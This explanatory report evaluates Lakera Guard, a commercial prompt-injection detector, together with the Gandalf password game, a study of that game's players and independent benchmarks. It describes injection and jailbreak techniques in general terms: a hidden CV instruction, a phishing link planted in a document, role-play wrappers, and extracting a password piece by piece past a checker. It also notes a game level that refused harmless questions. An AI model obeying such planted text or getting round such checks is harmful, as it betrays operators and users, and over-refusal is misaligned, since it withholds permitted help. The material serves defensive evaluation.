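# Lakera Guard and the Gandalf game: commercial detection of prompt injection

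## What Lakera Guard does and what its maker claims

Lakera Guard is a commercial service that screens the text going into and coming out of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Businesses that build assistants on these models use it to catch text meant to override the assistant's instructions, and to stop private data or offensive content from getting out. Its core is a guardrail classifier, a model separate from the application's own that labels text as safe or unsafe. Lakera, a start-up from Zurich, launched the service in 2023. Check Point, an Israeli security company, has owned Lakera since late 2025 and now sells the service as AI Guardrails, though the service's privacy data sheet still has "Lakera Guard" beneath the new name (Check Point, 2026).

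### Why a model can be talked out of its instructions

A developer who builds on a language model gives it instructions in ordinary prose, such as "answer questions about our products, be polite, don't promise refunds". These instructions are called the system prompt. When someone uses the application, the software combines the system prompt with the user's message and any documents the task needs. According to Lakera's *Prompt injection attacks*, all of it reaches the model "as a single text block".

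In a similar attack on databases, called SQL injection, attackers typed commands into web forms meant for names and addresses, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this by sending the data separately, so that the database engine can never treat it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

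Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application's developer or user. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a user of a translation tool might ask it to print its system prompt instead of translating. In indirect injection, the attacker hides the text in something the model will read. David C's example is a job applicant who, without using the recruiter's system directly, puts invisible text in a CV telling the recruiter's screening model to approve the candidate.

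A jailbreak instead targets the safety rules that the model's maker trained into it. A user might ask the model to play a character with no rules, then ask that character a forbidden question. Lakera uses the term "prompt attack" to cover both injections and jailbreaks.

The term covers only inputs that try to override the model's instructions. In Check Point's *Prompt Defense*, a request to tell a joke is therefore not an attack, even if the application's owner dislikes jokes. A bare request for "the secret" isn't one either, because Check Point thinks developers shouldn't give a model secrets in the first place. That position is slightly awkward for the makers of Gandalf, a game in which players talk a model into revealing a password. Lakera likewise warns customers evaluating the product that a blunt question about building a bomb belongs to content moderation, which is a separate detector.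 Anyone who tests only the prompt-attack detector on such questions will record misses that the company doesn't count.

### One request through the product

Suppose a shop runs a support assistant that can answer questions and issue refunds. Before showing a customer the model's reply, the shop's software sends the exchange to Lakera Guard's API, the web address programs use to call the service. According to Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint*, each message carries a role label: "system" for the developer's instructions, "user" for the customer's words, "assistant" for the model's reply and "tool" for anything returned by an outside program. A project number determines which policy the service applies.

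Lakera Guard then runs the detectors named in that policy and returns a short response, whose main field, "flagged", is either true or false. On request, it adds a breakdown by detector. It does not block anything itself. The shop's software may withhold the reply, warn the customer, alert a security team or just log the result.

How Lakera Guard screens a message depends on the message's role label. It trusts system messages and does not screen them. It screens the latest user message as input, the latest assistant message as output, and tool messages as untrusted content. It uses earlier messages only as context, on the assumption that the application had them checked when they were new. A developer who pastes the system prompt into a user message will probably see it flagged, because the most common attacks resemble system instructions. Letting hostile text in under the system label is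 a worse mistake and harder to notice, because Lakera Guard does not check that text at all.

Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends a single check after the model has replied and before anyone sees the reply. One call costs less than two, and the detectors can analyze the question and the answer together. Customers can add an earlier check on the input alone, which saves the cost of running the model on a bad prompt and keeps private data from reaching an outside model provider.

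For a chatbot, a check after the model has written its reply is usually early enough, because the reply does no harm until someone reads it. An agent, a model that acts through tools such as email or a payment system, could do damage before it writes a final reply. Check Point therefore tells customers to screen every step: the tool's description, the model's call to the tool, and whatever the tool returns. Policies that set detectors for tool calls and tool responses arrived only in June 2026, with Check Point's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026).

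Retrieved documents go through the same detectors. A company with a fixed library can screen each file once, when someone uploads it, but web pages and other changing material need to be checked when they are used. When Lakera launched the product, it gave the example of an employee who asks an internal assistant when the firm first sold something in Europe. The assistant draws on a document in which an attacker has planted an instruction to show a phishing link. Lakera Guard can check the document, the question and the reply, and any of the three checks might catch the attack.

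Replies that appear word by word are harder to screen because the detectors may see only part of a sentence. Check Point gives the example of a harmless message about hobbies that is flagged at "I like to kill" but passes once "time by playing video games" arrives. A developer can hold text back until it passes, which is slower, or show it immediately and retract it if it is flagged.

How much of this protection a customer gets depends on how they connect to the service. Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, a plug-in that connects an open-source traffic gateway to Lakera Guard, scans only incoming prompts unless the operator changes a setting. It does not send the details of tool calls to Lakera. If Lakera's servers don't respond, the plug-in blocks the request unless the operator has set it to let such requests through.

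### Policies and sensitivity levels

A policy is a list of detectors plus a setting for how readily they flag. Check Point's *Policies* sorts the detectors into five groups:

- prompt defence, for injections and jailbreaks
- data leakage prevention, for personal details and other sensitive information
- content moderation, for hateful, sexual, violent or otherwise offensive text
- malicious links, which flags any link to a domain outside an approved list
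- agent behaviour defence, which looks for dangerous actions outside an agent's task and restricts the tools it may call

Customers can add detectors of their own by describing in plain language what to look for.

The detection rate of any such detector is the share of attacks, or of harmful texts, that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Both are needed to judge how well it works, because a detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate but couldn't tell harmful texts from harmless ones.

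The sensitivity setting trades missed attacks against false alarms. Each detector returns a confidence level, which Check Point's *Guard Results API Endpoint* lists from L1 ("confident") to L5 ("unlikely"), and the policy sets how confident a detector must be before the service flags the text. At L1, the service flags only the clearest cases and raises very few false alarms. L2 and L3 are stricter. At L4, which Check Point labels "Paranoid", it flags even text that is "less likely" to be an attack, so it misses very few attacks but raises more false alarms.

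The default level is L4, the strictest. Check Point warns that the default policy will probably flag too much for a live product. It advises customers to start in Detect mode, where the service logs its findings but always returns "false", then to begin blocking at L1, the most lenient level, and tighten from there. It says about 6,000 representative samples of a customer's traffic are typically enough to tune the detectors. A detection rate quoted without its level could therefore describe either the strictest setting or the most lenient.

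### What is known about the models

Little is public about how Lakera Guard's detectors work. According to Check Point's *AI Guardrails*, they combine "machine learning and language models with rule-based filters", and the company updates them daily. The document doesn't name the models or give their size, architecture or a breakdown of the training data. Lakera's release notes show that it has retrained the prompt-injection model to cover new variants of attacks and adjusted other models after customer complaints. Customers who run the software on their own machines get new base models at least every two weeks instead of daily.

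Lakera Guard's training data is part of its sales pitch. Check Point's *Introduction to AI Agent Security* describes a database of "tens of millions of attack data points" that grows by roughly 100,000 entries a day, drawn from public sources, developers, in-house testers and published research. Lakera also counts attacks typed by Gandalf players among its sources. Lakera's launch announcement gave the same two figures in nearly the same words. Three years of growth at 100,000 entries a day would have added about 110 million, so either the rate has been lower for much of that time or nobody has updated the total.

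### Lakera's case for a separate detector

Lakera argues that breaking into ordinary software takes technical skill, while anyone who can write a sentence, in any language, can try to manipulate a language model. New tricks spread quickly, so a defence that isn't updated becomes less effective. According to Lakera, a dedicated service can be updated after an attack to protect every customer the next day, without any of them changing their code.

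Lakera Guard also works with any model, as Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* emphasizes. This is easy to believe, since the service reads only text and needs no access to the model's internals. Lakera's *The leading security platform to secure your AI future* gives a good practical reason for keeping the check separate from the model. Providers change their models without much notice, so if an application relies on the model's own resistance, that resistance may change overnight. A large firm can also set one policy centrally for dozens of applications.

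To be useful, the screening must also be fast and raise few false alarms. Announcing its autumn release, Lakera (2025) called false positives "a credibility killer" and introduced automatic tuning to each application's normal traffic. Dropbox was an early customer, and its *How we use Lakera Guard to secure our LLMs* reports that several product teams worried about delay because many of their prompts ran past 8,000 characters. Work with Lakera brought a sevenfold improvement on prompts of that length, according to the same article. Dropbox is also an investor in Lakera, so its praise isn't quite neutral.

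### From start-up to Check Point

David Haber, Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft founded Lakera in 2021. Lakera promised that the first version of Lakera Guard, a private beta, would also detect hallucinations, meaning model output that doesn't fit the material the model was given. Check Point's current list of detectors doesn't include one for hallucinations.

On 16 September 2025, Check Point (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Lakera, but gave no price. Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* reported an estimate of $300 million for the business of about 70 people. The deal closed in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Check Point (2026) put the cost at approximately $190 million "net cash consideration" in its annual results. The two figures may not be comparable, because net cash consideration normally excludes cash the acquired company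 already holds and would not include payment in shares.

In late 2026 customers can buy AI Guardrails alone or as part of AI Agent Security, an early-access product that also inventories a company's agents and rates their risks. The *Check Point AI Defense Plane* listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's software store, prices 10 million screening requests a year at $74,000, or about three quarters of a cent each.

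### The advertised figures

Lakera and Check Point have published several sets of numbers, and they differ.

| Source and date | Detection | False positives | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check Point, press release, September 2025 | above 98% | below 0.5% | under 50 ms |
| Lakera, autumn 2025 release | not given | as low as 0.1–0.2%, after tuning | under 40 ms for short prompts, under about 200 ms for book-length ones |
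| Lakera, product page, undated | 97.7% score on PINT, a prompt-injection benchmark | 0.16% | under 17 ms |
| Lakera, evaluation guide, undated | not given | about 0.1% on the customer's live data | under 150 ms |
| Check Point, API guide, current in late 2026 | not given | typically below 0.5%, after calibration | not given |
| Lakera, home page, current in late 2026 | not given | 0.01% in live use | not given |

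The false-positive figures range from 0.01% to 0.5%, a difference large enough to change how a security team would work. If one in a thousand of the 10 million requests in the Amazon listing were an attack, a service with 98% detection would catch 9,800 attacks and miss 200. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it would also flag about 50,000 harmless requests, so about five in six flags would be wrong. At 0.01%, it would flag only about 1,000 harmless requests, and about one in eleven flags would be wrong.

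Lakera also promises on its home page to cut risk by "3–4 orders of magnitude". A detector that catches 98% of attacks lets one in fifty through, which is a reduction of less than two orders of magnitude. A reduction of three would require catching 99.9%. Lakera does not explain what it means by risk, and it may mean something other than missed attacks.

Neither the press release nor the home page describes a test method. In a short passage on testing in the autumn 2025 release, Lakera reports using "representative workloads across industries" and a fixed test set-up. The only data set it names is an internal multilingual benchmark, which it used to test its new content-moderation model. It gives no data set, sample size or sensitivity level for the false-positive and delay figures in the table. The missing sensitivity level is the most serious gap, because detection above 98% and false positives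 below 0.5% would be a strong result if both came from the same setting on the same traffic, but a much weaker one if the detection rate came from L4 and the false-positive rate from L1. Measuring a false-positive rate on live traffic also requires somebody to read the flagged messages and decide which were innocent, and Lakera does not say who did this.

Check Point advises customers to test the product themselves by gathering attacks and normal traffic, comparing the sensitivity levels, and allowing two to four weeks for a full trial. It adds that accuracy on a small or untuned set-up "is not representative". This is fair advice for customers, since detectors do behave differently on different traffic. It also gives the company a way to answer any outside researcher who reports a poor result, because outsiders seldom have a customer's live traffic to tune on.

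## The Gandalf game and the 2025 study of its players

Lakera has published far more about Gandalf, its password game, than about the detectors it sells. The game began at an internal hackathon in which one team of employees built defences and another attacked them. Lakera put the game online in May 2023 and uses the players' attacks to improve Lakera Guard. In late 2024, it ran a randomised experiment on the players.

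### How the game works

The password is in the model's system prompt. A player types messages, reads the replies and enters a guess in a separate box. A correct guess opens the next level. Lakera says the original seven levels differ in the system prompt, the check on the player's message and the check on the model's reply.

| Level | Defence |
|---|---|
| 1 | None: the model knows the password and has no instruction to hide it |
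| 2 | An instruction not to reveal the password |
| 3 | The same instruction, plus a filter that blocks any reply containing the password |
| 4 | The same instruction, plus a second language model that reads the message and the reply and looks for a leak |
| 5 | The same instruction, plus a filter that blocks messages containing "password" or "secret" |
| 6 | The same instruction, plus a second language model that blocks messages about the password |
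| 7 | The checks from levels 3, 4 and 6 together |

The levels don't get steadily harder. Lakera rates level 4 among the hardest, though its defense checks only one exchange at a time, so a player can collect the password in pieces. Lakera was surprised at how easily people beat level 6, where the checking model was too lenient. Anyone who finishes level 7 can try an eighth level, which Lakera keeps changing.

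A correct password guess also labels the attack as a success, without a human judge. Testers often can't tell whether an attack worked, so they ask whether the prompt looked malicious instead. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gandalf the Red* that this makes a defence look better than it is, because the defence may stop obvious attempts but miss subtle ones that succeed. Gandalf's label is more trustworthy, but it applies to a whole session rather than to a single message, since a player may have pieced the password together from several replies.

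About 20 days after the launch, Lakera counted almost 9 million interactions from more than 200,000 people. By 2025, according to Pfister and colleagues, over a million players had sent more than 40 million prompts and guesses and spent a combined 25 years on the game. In May 2026 Lakera reported more than 80 million prompts and 30 years of play. By these figures, the second 40 million prompts took about five years of play, or four seconds each. People don't type that fast, so either scripts sent many of the prompts or Lakera updates the two counters at different times.

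### What happens to the players' prompts

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023), in *Practice Your Security Prompting Skills*, called the game "a great teaching tool". One of his readers quoted the game's disclaimer, in which Lakera reserved the right to use "fully anonymized input" to improve the game and for its "work on AI safety". The quoted text doesn't mention a commercial product.

Later statements are more direct. That October, Lakera (2023) named the game as a source for Lakera Guard's database. In an article on a newer version of the game, Lakera writes that insights from years of play "directly power" Lakera Guard. Some people have worked on both. For example, Václav Volhejn designed the first version of Gandalf and then moved to the prompt-injection detector, according to Lakera's *Gandalf Livestream* (2023).

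None of these statements gives the share of the training data that comes from the game, or compares detectors trained with and without players' prompts. Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, told Fortune (2024) that the game brings in tens of thousands of "uniquely new attacks every day". About 88% of the prompts in the 2024 experiment were unique, but that figure counts any difference in text. Players often sent several slight variations of one attempt, so there were fewer new ideas than unique prompts.

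The game's prompts alone can't train a detector. A detector has to learn to tell attacks from harmless text, and the game supplies no harmless text because every player is an attacker. Some of the prompts may not be attacks by Check Point's definition, because players often begin by just asking for the password.

### Are the levels too easy?

Soon after the launch, Lakera reported that only 8% of players got past level 7. In *LLMs are insecure*, antonz, who claims no expertise in security or machine learning, describes taking five minutes to find a single short prompt that beat all seven levels, though it sometimes took a few tries. A slightly longer prompt then beat level 8, also after some retries. antonz concludes from this that AI security is weak.

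Lakera doesn't seem to have answered antonz directly, but its general position is that players are supposed to win. Haber said in Fierce Network's *Prompt hacking is an Achilles' heel for AI* that the early levels offer "less protection than what we expect enterprises to deploy today". In *Lakera*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a company speaker presented the game as a way to learn "how easy it is to hack LLMs" and added that ten-year-olds are very good at it.

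This answer is reasonable for the early levels, since a game that nobody could win would teach very little, but it is weaker for level 7. Haber also told Fierce Network that the later levels reproduce the best protections that existing models can provide, and that more than 200,000 people had solved level 7. If he is right, antonz beat defences similar to those many businesses were relying on. Mateo Rojas-Carulla, Lakera's chief scientist, concedes in Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a summary of the study for a wider audience, that the game's defences often stop a first attempt, "but eventually they all fall". Lakera Guard is not among the defences on those seven levels, so antonz's success is not evidence of how well the product works.

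Level 8 has held up better. In *Hacking Gandalf*, mitchelllisle (2026) still got through the first seven levels in June 2026 but not the eighth. A model can protect its password by refusing nearly everything, but nobody would want to use such a model. In 2023, several of Schneier's readers complained that level 8 refused harmless questions and told people writing in English that it could only speak English.

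### A score that includes honest users

Pfister and colleagues built their study around this trade-off. They argue that researchers usually test defences on fixed lists of attacks, many of which model providers already block, while a real attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. Most tests also don't measure how a defence affects users who mean no harm.

Their threat model, a formal description of who attacks what and how, has three parties: a developer, an attacker and an honest user. Its basic unit is the session, the sequence of messages that one person sends. In the game, one player's attempt at one level is a session. An attacker needs only one success, so a defence wins an attacker's session only by stopping every attempt. An honest user's session counts as complete only if the defence never blocks a message in it. This gives two measures:

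- The attacker failure rate, Q, is the share of attacker sessions with no success.
- The session completion rate, R, is the share of honest sessions in which the defence blocks nothing.

Developer utility, V, combines them:

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

The weight λ (lambda) runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how much the developer cares about honest users compared with security. Suppose defence 1 stops 90% of attackers and leaves 80% of honest sessions undisturbed, while defence 2 stops 70% of attackers and leaves 98% of honest sessions undisturbed. At λ = 0.5, defence 1 scores higher, 0.85 to 0.84. At λ = 0.8, defence 2 scores higher, 0.924 to 0.82. The scores are equal at a λ of about 0.53, so a small increase from 0.5 is enough to make defence 2 the better choice.

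The attacker failure rate depends on players' patience as well as on the defence, because a player who gets bored and leaves counts as a failed attacker. Pfister and colleagues therefore also report how many attempts successful players needed. With GPT-4 as a general assistant, the average rose from 1.4 attempts with no defence to 86.6 with all the defences combined.

### The experiment

From 1 October to 7 November 2024, a growing share of visitors to Gandalf, and eventually all of them, saw a modified game. The software assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three applications. The first was a general assistant. The second was a chatbot meant to discuss only wizards, to represent a customer-service bot with a narrow subject. The third summarised whatever the player typed, to imitate indirect injection.

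The game had six levels of defence:

- A: no defence
- B: a short instruction in the system prompt
- C1: B plus a substring check, which looks for particular words in the message or the reply
- C2: B plus a prompted general model, an ordinary language model asked to judge whether the player is misbehaving or has extracted the password
- C3: a long, detailed instruction in the system prompt
- D: C1, C2 and C3 combined

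Players played the three C levels in random order and had to beat all of them to reach D. With a fixed order, only players who had beaten the other two would have reached the last C level. The study collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players over 36,286 sessions. The prompts are in Lakera's *Gandalf* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and the code is also public, so outsiders can check the analysis.

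Players could leave the experiment for the ordinary game. Even when every visitor saw the experiment first, players sent about 70% of prompts to the ordinary levels. Those who stayed in the experiment may have been unusually keen or patient.

### Narrow applications and combined defences

Players solved fewer levels when the application had a narrower task, regardless of the model. The table gives the average number of levels solved per player.

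| Application | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 1.95 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| Wizard chatbot | 1.81 | 1.12 | 1.37 |
| Summariser | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

This supports the old advice to give software no more freedom than its job requires. Pfister and colleagues ran their harmless prompts only through the general assistant, however, so they didn't measure how the restriction affects legitimate use. The type of application also changed which attacks worked. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions succeeded much more often against the summariser than against the general assistant, which already tended to treat the player's message as a request.

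The combined level, D, was the hardest. Pfister and colleagues report that, of the players who reached it, 2.9% beat it in the general assistant, 6.3% in the summariser and 6.4% in the wizard chatbot. The general assistant was the easiest target overall but had the lowest success rate at this level, possibly because of selection. About 24% of players beat all the C levels in the general assistant, but only about 6% did so in the summariser, so the few who reached level D in the summariser were probably better players.

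The percentages also look low beside the session data in the appendix, where between 0% and 42% of attacker sessions at level D succeeded, depending on the model and application. The lower figures equal the number of winners divided by the number of players who had beaten the C levels, which probably includes some who never sent a prompt to level D. Few players reached level D, so neither set of figures is precise.

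To find out why combining defences helps, Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each C-level session in the general assistant and the wizard chatbot. They removed duplicates and prompts that the short instruction already stopped, then tested the rest against all three C-level defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks were blocked by all three, while about 87% were blocked by at least one. The defences caught different attacks, which is the argument for using several different defences together, known as defence in depth.

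Blocking every prompt that any of the three defences flags also stops many legitimate users. On a set of deliberately difficult but harmless prompts, only 62% got through under this rule, compared with 99% when all three defences had to flag a prompt before it was blocked. A developer can also choose a rule between these two. At λ = 0.75, the best rule for combining the defences scored 0.85, compared with 0.78 for requiring all three to agree and 0.68 for blocking on any flag.

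The prompted general model used as a checker, C2, was weaker than the researchers expected. When it guarded the general assistant running on GPT-3.5, only 15% of attacker sessions failed. The researchers suggest this was because the checker was the same model as the one it guarded, so the same tricks could fool both, and because the examples in its instructions helped mainly against attacks that closely resembled them. A few months earlier, Fortune had quoted a sales pitch that made the first argument: "You can't be using ChatGPT to secure ChatGPT". The experiment didn't test a checker built on a different model or a specialised guardrail classifier, so it can't show how much either would help. Pfister and colleagues also put more work into the strict system prompt than into the checker, and they warn readers not to rank the types of defence by these results.

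### What the defences cost honest users

Since Gandalf has no honest users, Pfister and colleagues used other prompts to represent them. They took 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection of chats and wrote 60 harmless ones designed to set off false alarms. The 60 include a request for good ways to protect a password and a request to spell a sentence backwards for a treasure hunt.

With GPT-4, the combined defence wrongly blocked 1.9% of the ordinary prompts and 26.3% of the difficult ones. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 11.0% and 42.0%. Sixty prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 on the difficult set runs from about 16% to 40%. But the gap between ordinary and difficult prompts is wide enough to matter to a company choosing a detector. Staff who write to an IT help desk often ask about passwords, and a false-positive rate measured on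 general chat would be a poor guide to how often the defence would block their messages.

Strict system prompts also affected the replies the model did give, making them shorter and changing their content, which the completion rate doesn't measure. GPT-4's median reply was about 15% shorter than the undefended model's with the long instruction, and about 2% shorter with the short one. Pfister and colleagues take this as a sign of worse answers, which is plausible, but they didn't ask anyone to rate the replies, and some readers might prefer shorter ones.

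### Ending a session after repeated flags

An application can use an attacker's failed attempts to stop later ones. Pfister and colleagues tested a simple way to do this, in which the application ends the session once the defence has flagged a set number of messages. They took successful sessions from the general assistant and the wizard chatbot in which the final prompt had got past every defence, ran all the earlier prompts through the defences, and counted the flags. Ending the session after three flags from the combined defence would have stopped 75% of these attacks.

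To represent honest users, the researchers combined unrelated harmless prompts into sessions as long as the attackers' and assumed that each prompt had the same independent chance of a false flag. Under that assumption, a limit of three flags would end about one in a thousand honest ten-message sessions at the lower GPT-4 rate above (1.9% of messages falsely flagged) and about half of them at the higher rate (26.3%). In its summary of the study, Lakera suggests a limit of four, which it describes as a large gain in security "without large impacts on usability". At the higher rate, that limit would still end about a quarter of these sessions.

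Real false alarms are also likely to cluster among a few people, because someone who asks one question about ciphers will probably ask another. Those people would keep losing their sessions, while most users would never notice the rule. The 75% figure is best read as the rule's effect on people who don't know it exists, because the players didn't know about any limit and had no reason to avoid flags. An attacker who expected to be cut off could be more careful or come back in a new session.

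### What the study can't settle

Twenty-five of the paper's 26 authors worked at Lakera, which sells the kind of layered defence that the paper recommends. The public data and code reduce the concern about this conflict of interest, but the company still chose the questions and the defences. The players' only goal was to extract a password, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the results generalise to other applications, including agents.

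The models are also old, and the newest one that players faced dates from July 2024. The researchers later sent the recorded prompts to the stronger GPT-4o, and more of them passed unblocked. Many of those replies still didn't reveal the password. They counted as unblocked because the test detected refusals by their standard phrases and missed those worded differently. For the first three weeks, the strict system prompt in the general assistant also mistakenly contained a wrong password alongside the right one. Pfister and colleagues believe this made little difference but didn't investigate.

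Neither the paper nor its appendices test Lakera Guard. The only Lakera detector they include is an internal one for personal information, which the researchers used to clean the data before releasing it. It flagged about 700 prompts, of which 33 were confirmed as real cases, mostly email addresses, after a GPT-4o-mini filter and a manual check. Pfister and colleagues explain that most flags were bound to be wrong because real cases were very rare in this data and they had set the detector to miss as few as possible.

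Players can attack Lakera Guard itself in a newer game, *Gandalf: Agent Breaker*, which has ten mock applications with five levels each. At the last level, every prompt has to pass Lakera Guard. Lakera explains the game's scoring in detail but doesn't report how often players succeed.

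## What independent tests found

### Lakera's own benchmark

The 97.7% score that Lakera advertises comes from a benchmark it built itself, the Prompt Injection Test (PINT). Lakera said the benchmark had 3,007 English inputs at its release. They include attacks that use public and proprietary techniques, harmless texts written to provoke false alarms, and long documents that might be difficult for a detector.

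Lakera keeps the inputs to its PINT benchmark private. Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* argues that developers have fitted their detectors so closely to every public benchmark that the scores no longer mean much. It adds that 99% accuracy on a public dataset "does not translate into being an effective defense in practice". A private test avoids this overfitting, and Lakera can replace the inputs if developers start tuning to PINT as well.

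Outsiders can't check PINT because the test is private. Lakera chose the test's attacks and harmless texts, and it sells one of the products being ranked. It also trains its detectors on attacks it has collected. If PINT's proprietary attacks come from the same collection, they will be easier for Lakera Guard than for a rival, even if none of them were used in training. The 97.7% score is undated and doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

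### BELLS

In January and February 2025, the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety organisation in Paris, tested Lakera Guard and ten other systems. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) reports the results. The benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 versions disguised with jailbreak techniques. Six of the systems were general-purpose models that the researchers asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

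Lakera Guard ranked eighth of eleven systems, with a false-positive rate of 10.1%. All six general models ranked above it, as did Nvidia's NeMo guardrail, which in this test was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. The three systems below Lakera Guard were all specialised detectors.

The ranking depends on a weighted score, which CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. In symbols:

S = 0.25J + 0.25D + 0.5(1 − F)

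J is the detection rate on jailbreaks, D is the detection rate on direct harmful requests, and F is the false-positive rate on plain harmless prompts. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.93, and Lakera Guard scored 0.81. The systems in fourth to seventh place scored between 0.82 and 0.85, but their margins of error overlap with Lakera Guard's, so only the top three (GPT-4, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) were clearly ahead of it.

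The paper's main table gives Lakera Guard a detection rate of 77.8% on direct requests and 66.5% on jailbreaks, but the two columns seem to be swapped. A second table breaks down the results for direct requests by type of harm, and Lakera Guard's eleven figures there average 66.5%. Other systems show the same mismatch. For example, a detector called LLM Guard catches 79.9% of direct requests in the main table but almost none in the breakdown. Correcting the columns would not change the ranking, because the score weights the two rates equally.

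Lakera Guard probably caught about two thirds of direct harmful requests and 78% of disguised ones. It caught 90% of requests about malware and hacking, but only 63% of those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All six general models caught every request about those threats.

### BELLS-O

A later, larger benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), measured speed and cost as well as detection and false alarms. The version presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covered 28 systems, and the revised version covers 33. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells guardrails.

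The tests used Lakera Guard with its default policy. The table compares its results on each test with those of a strong competitor. GPT-5.2 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and PIGuard and Qwen3Guard are open guardrail classifiers that anyone can run.

| Test | Lakera Guard: detection | Lakera Guard: false positives | Competitor | Competitor: detection | Competitor: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
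| Prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% | PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Harmful requests | 89.6% | 20.3% | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harmful replies | 93.9% | 14.0% | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 95.8% | 0.0% |

Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate of any system on both kinds of attack, but also the highest false-positive rate on all four tests.

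The comparison with PIGuard is the most useful one for a buyer worried about prompt injection. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis built PIGuard to correct a common fault in prompt injection detectors: flagging any text that contains words often found in attacks. WashU's *Model developed in Ning Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* reports that when they tested existing models on 339 examples containing such words, the models often did barely better than guessing.

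The injection test has 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless prompts from two public datasets. By the published rates, Lakera Guard caught about 18 more attacks than PIGuard, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. It also wrongly flagged about 239 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for PIGuard. However, PIGuard can't replace all of Lakera Guard, because on jailbreaks it caught only 72.7% of attacks and wrongly flagged 58.5% of harmless prompts.

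The BELLS-O results also qualify the earlier study's "bitter lesson" that detecting misuse requires the broad abilities of a general model. The best specialised classifiers matched the best general models at recognising harmful content, and specialised systems were typically about five times as fast. General models still did better on jailbreaks, with high detection rates and far fewer false alarms.

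Lakera Guard took 0.21 seconds per prompt on average, including network time. This is longer than the delays Lakera advertises, but those may not include network time. General models typically took about 1.1 seconds on the attack tests.

BELLS-O records Lakera Guard's cost as zero because the researchers used its free tier. At the Amazon price, 1,000 requests would cost $7.40. The most expensive general model in the attack tests cost $1.26 per 1,000 prompts, and PIGuard cost about seven cents in computing time. Longer prompts would make the general models more expensive, but Lakera Guard at the Amazon price may not be cheaper than a general model.

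### Attack form or harmful intent

The 81.9% false-positive rate on jailbreaks comes partly from a disagreement about what counts as a false positive. Waibl and colleagues built their own jailbreak set by putting harmful and harmless requests into the same kinds of wrapper, such as a role-play in which the model has no rules. They labelled each prompt by the request inside it. If a prompt tells the model to drop its rules and then asks for gardening advice, BELLS-O labels it harmless and counts flagging it as a false positive.

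Under Lakera's definition of a prompt attack, flagging that prompt is correct, whatever question it contains. There is a good practical case for this view, since few honest users write jailbreaks and an attacker might test a wrapper on an innocent question first.

The case for the BELLS-O rule is that some people write elaborate prompts for innocent reasons, especially for fiction. An operator also can't tell which flagged messages are dangerous if the detector reacts only to the wrapper. But CeSIA was less strict in 2025, when it left harmless prompts in jailbreak wrappers out of the BELLS score because, it said, the disguise "adds ambiguity to the content even for benign requests". In one of the three datasets behind the 81.9%, all 836 harmless prompts wrap the same sentence, so they show how Lakera Guard reacts to many wrappers but very little about how it treats different questions.

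The dispute doesn't explain all the false alarms. The researchers also reported results for each technique in their own jailbreak set. When they buried a request in structured text such as a fake policy file, Lakera Guard flagged every prompt, harmful or harmless. Lakera could fairly call those prompts attacks. But another technique only translates the request into a less common language, and it is hard to call a harmless question in Bengali an attack under any definition. Lakera Guard flagged 20% of the harmless questions after translation. Two more techniques place the request in a list of everyday questions and answers, on subjects such as tidying a sock drawer. Even when every question in the list was harmless, Lakera Guard flagged 41% of the prompts for one technique and 49% for the other. GPT-5.2 flagged 1% of the harmless prompts for each of these three techniques.

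### Ordinary harmless prompts

The content-moderation test avoids the dispute because its prompts have no wrappers. Its 300 harmless prompts are everyday requests. Two thirds came from an existing dataset, and the researchers wrote the rest. Two of the researchers approved each prompt as unambiguously harmless.

Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of the harmless requests, or about 61 (95% confidence interval 16.2% to 25.2%). None of the other 23 systems flagged more than 2.3%. Lakera Guard also flagged 14.0% of harmless replies, and the next highest rate was 6.9%. These results were not a one-off, since accuracy barely changed when the researchers ran the requests five times and the replies four times. In a run about six months earlier, Lakera Guard had flagged 16.0% of harmless requests. Waibl and colleagues think an update by Lakera is the most likely reason for the rise.

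The default policy probably explains much of this. According to Check Point, it applies to any request sent without a project number and runs the detectors for prompt attacks, harmful content, personal details and unknown links at the strictest level.

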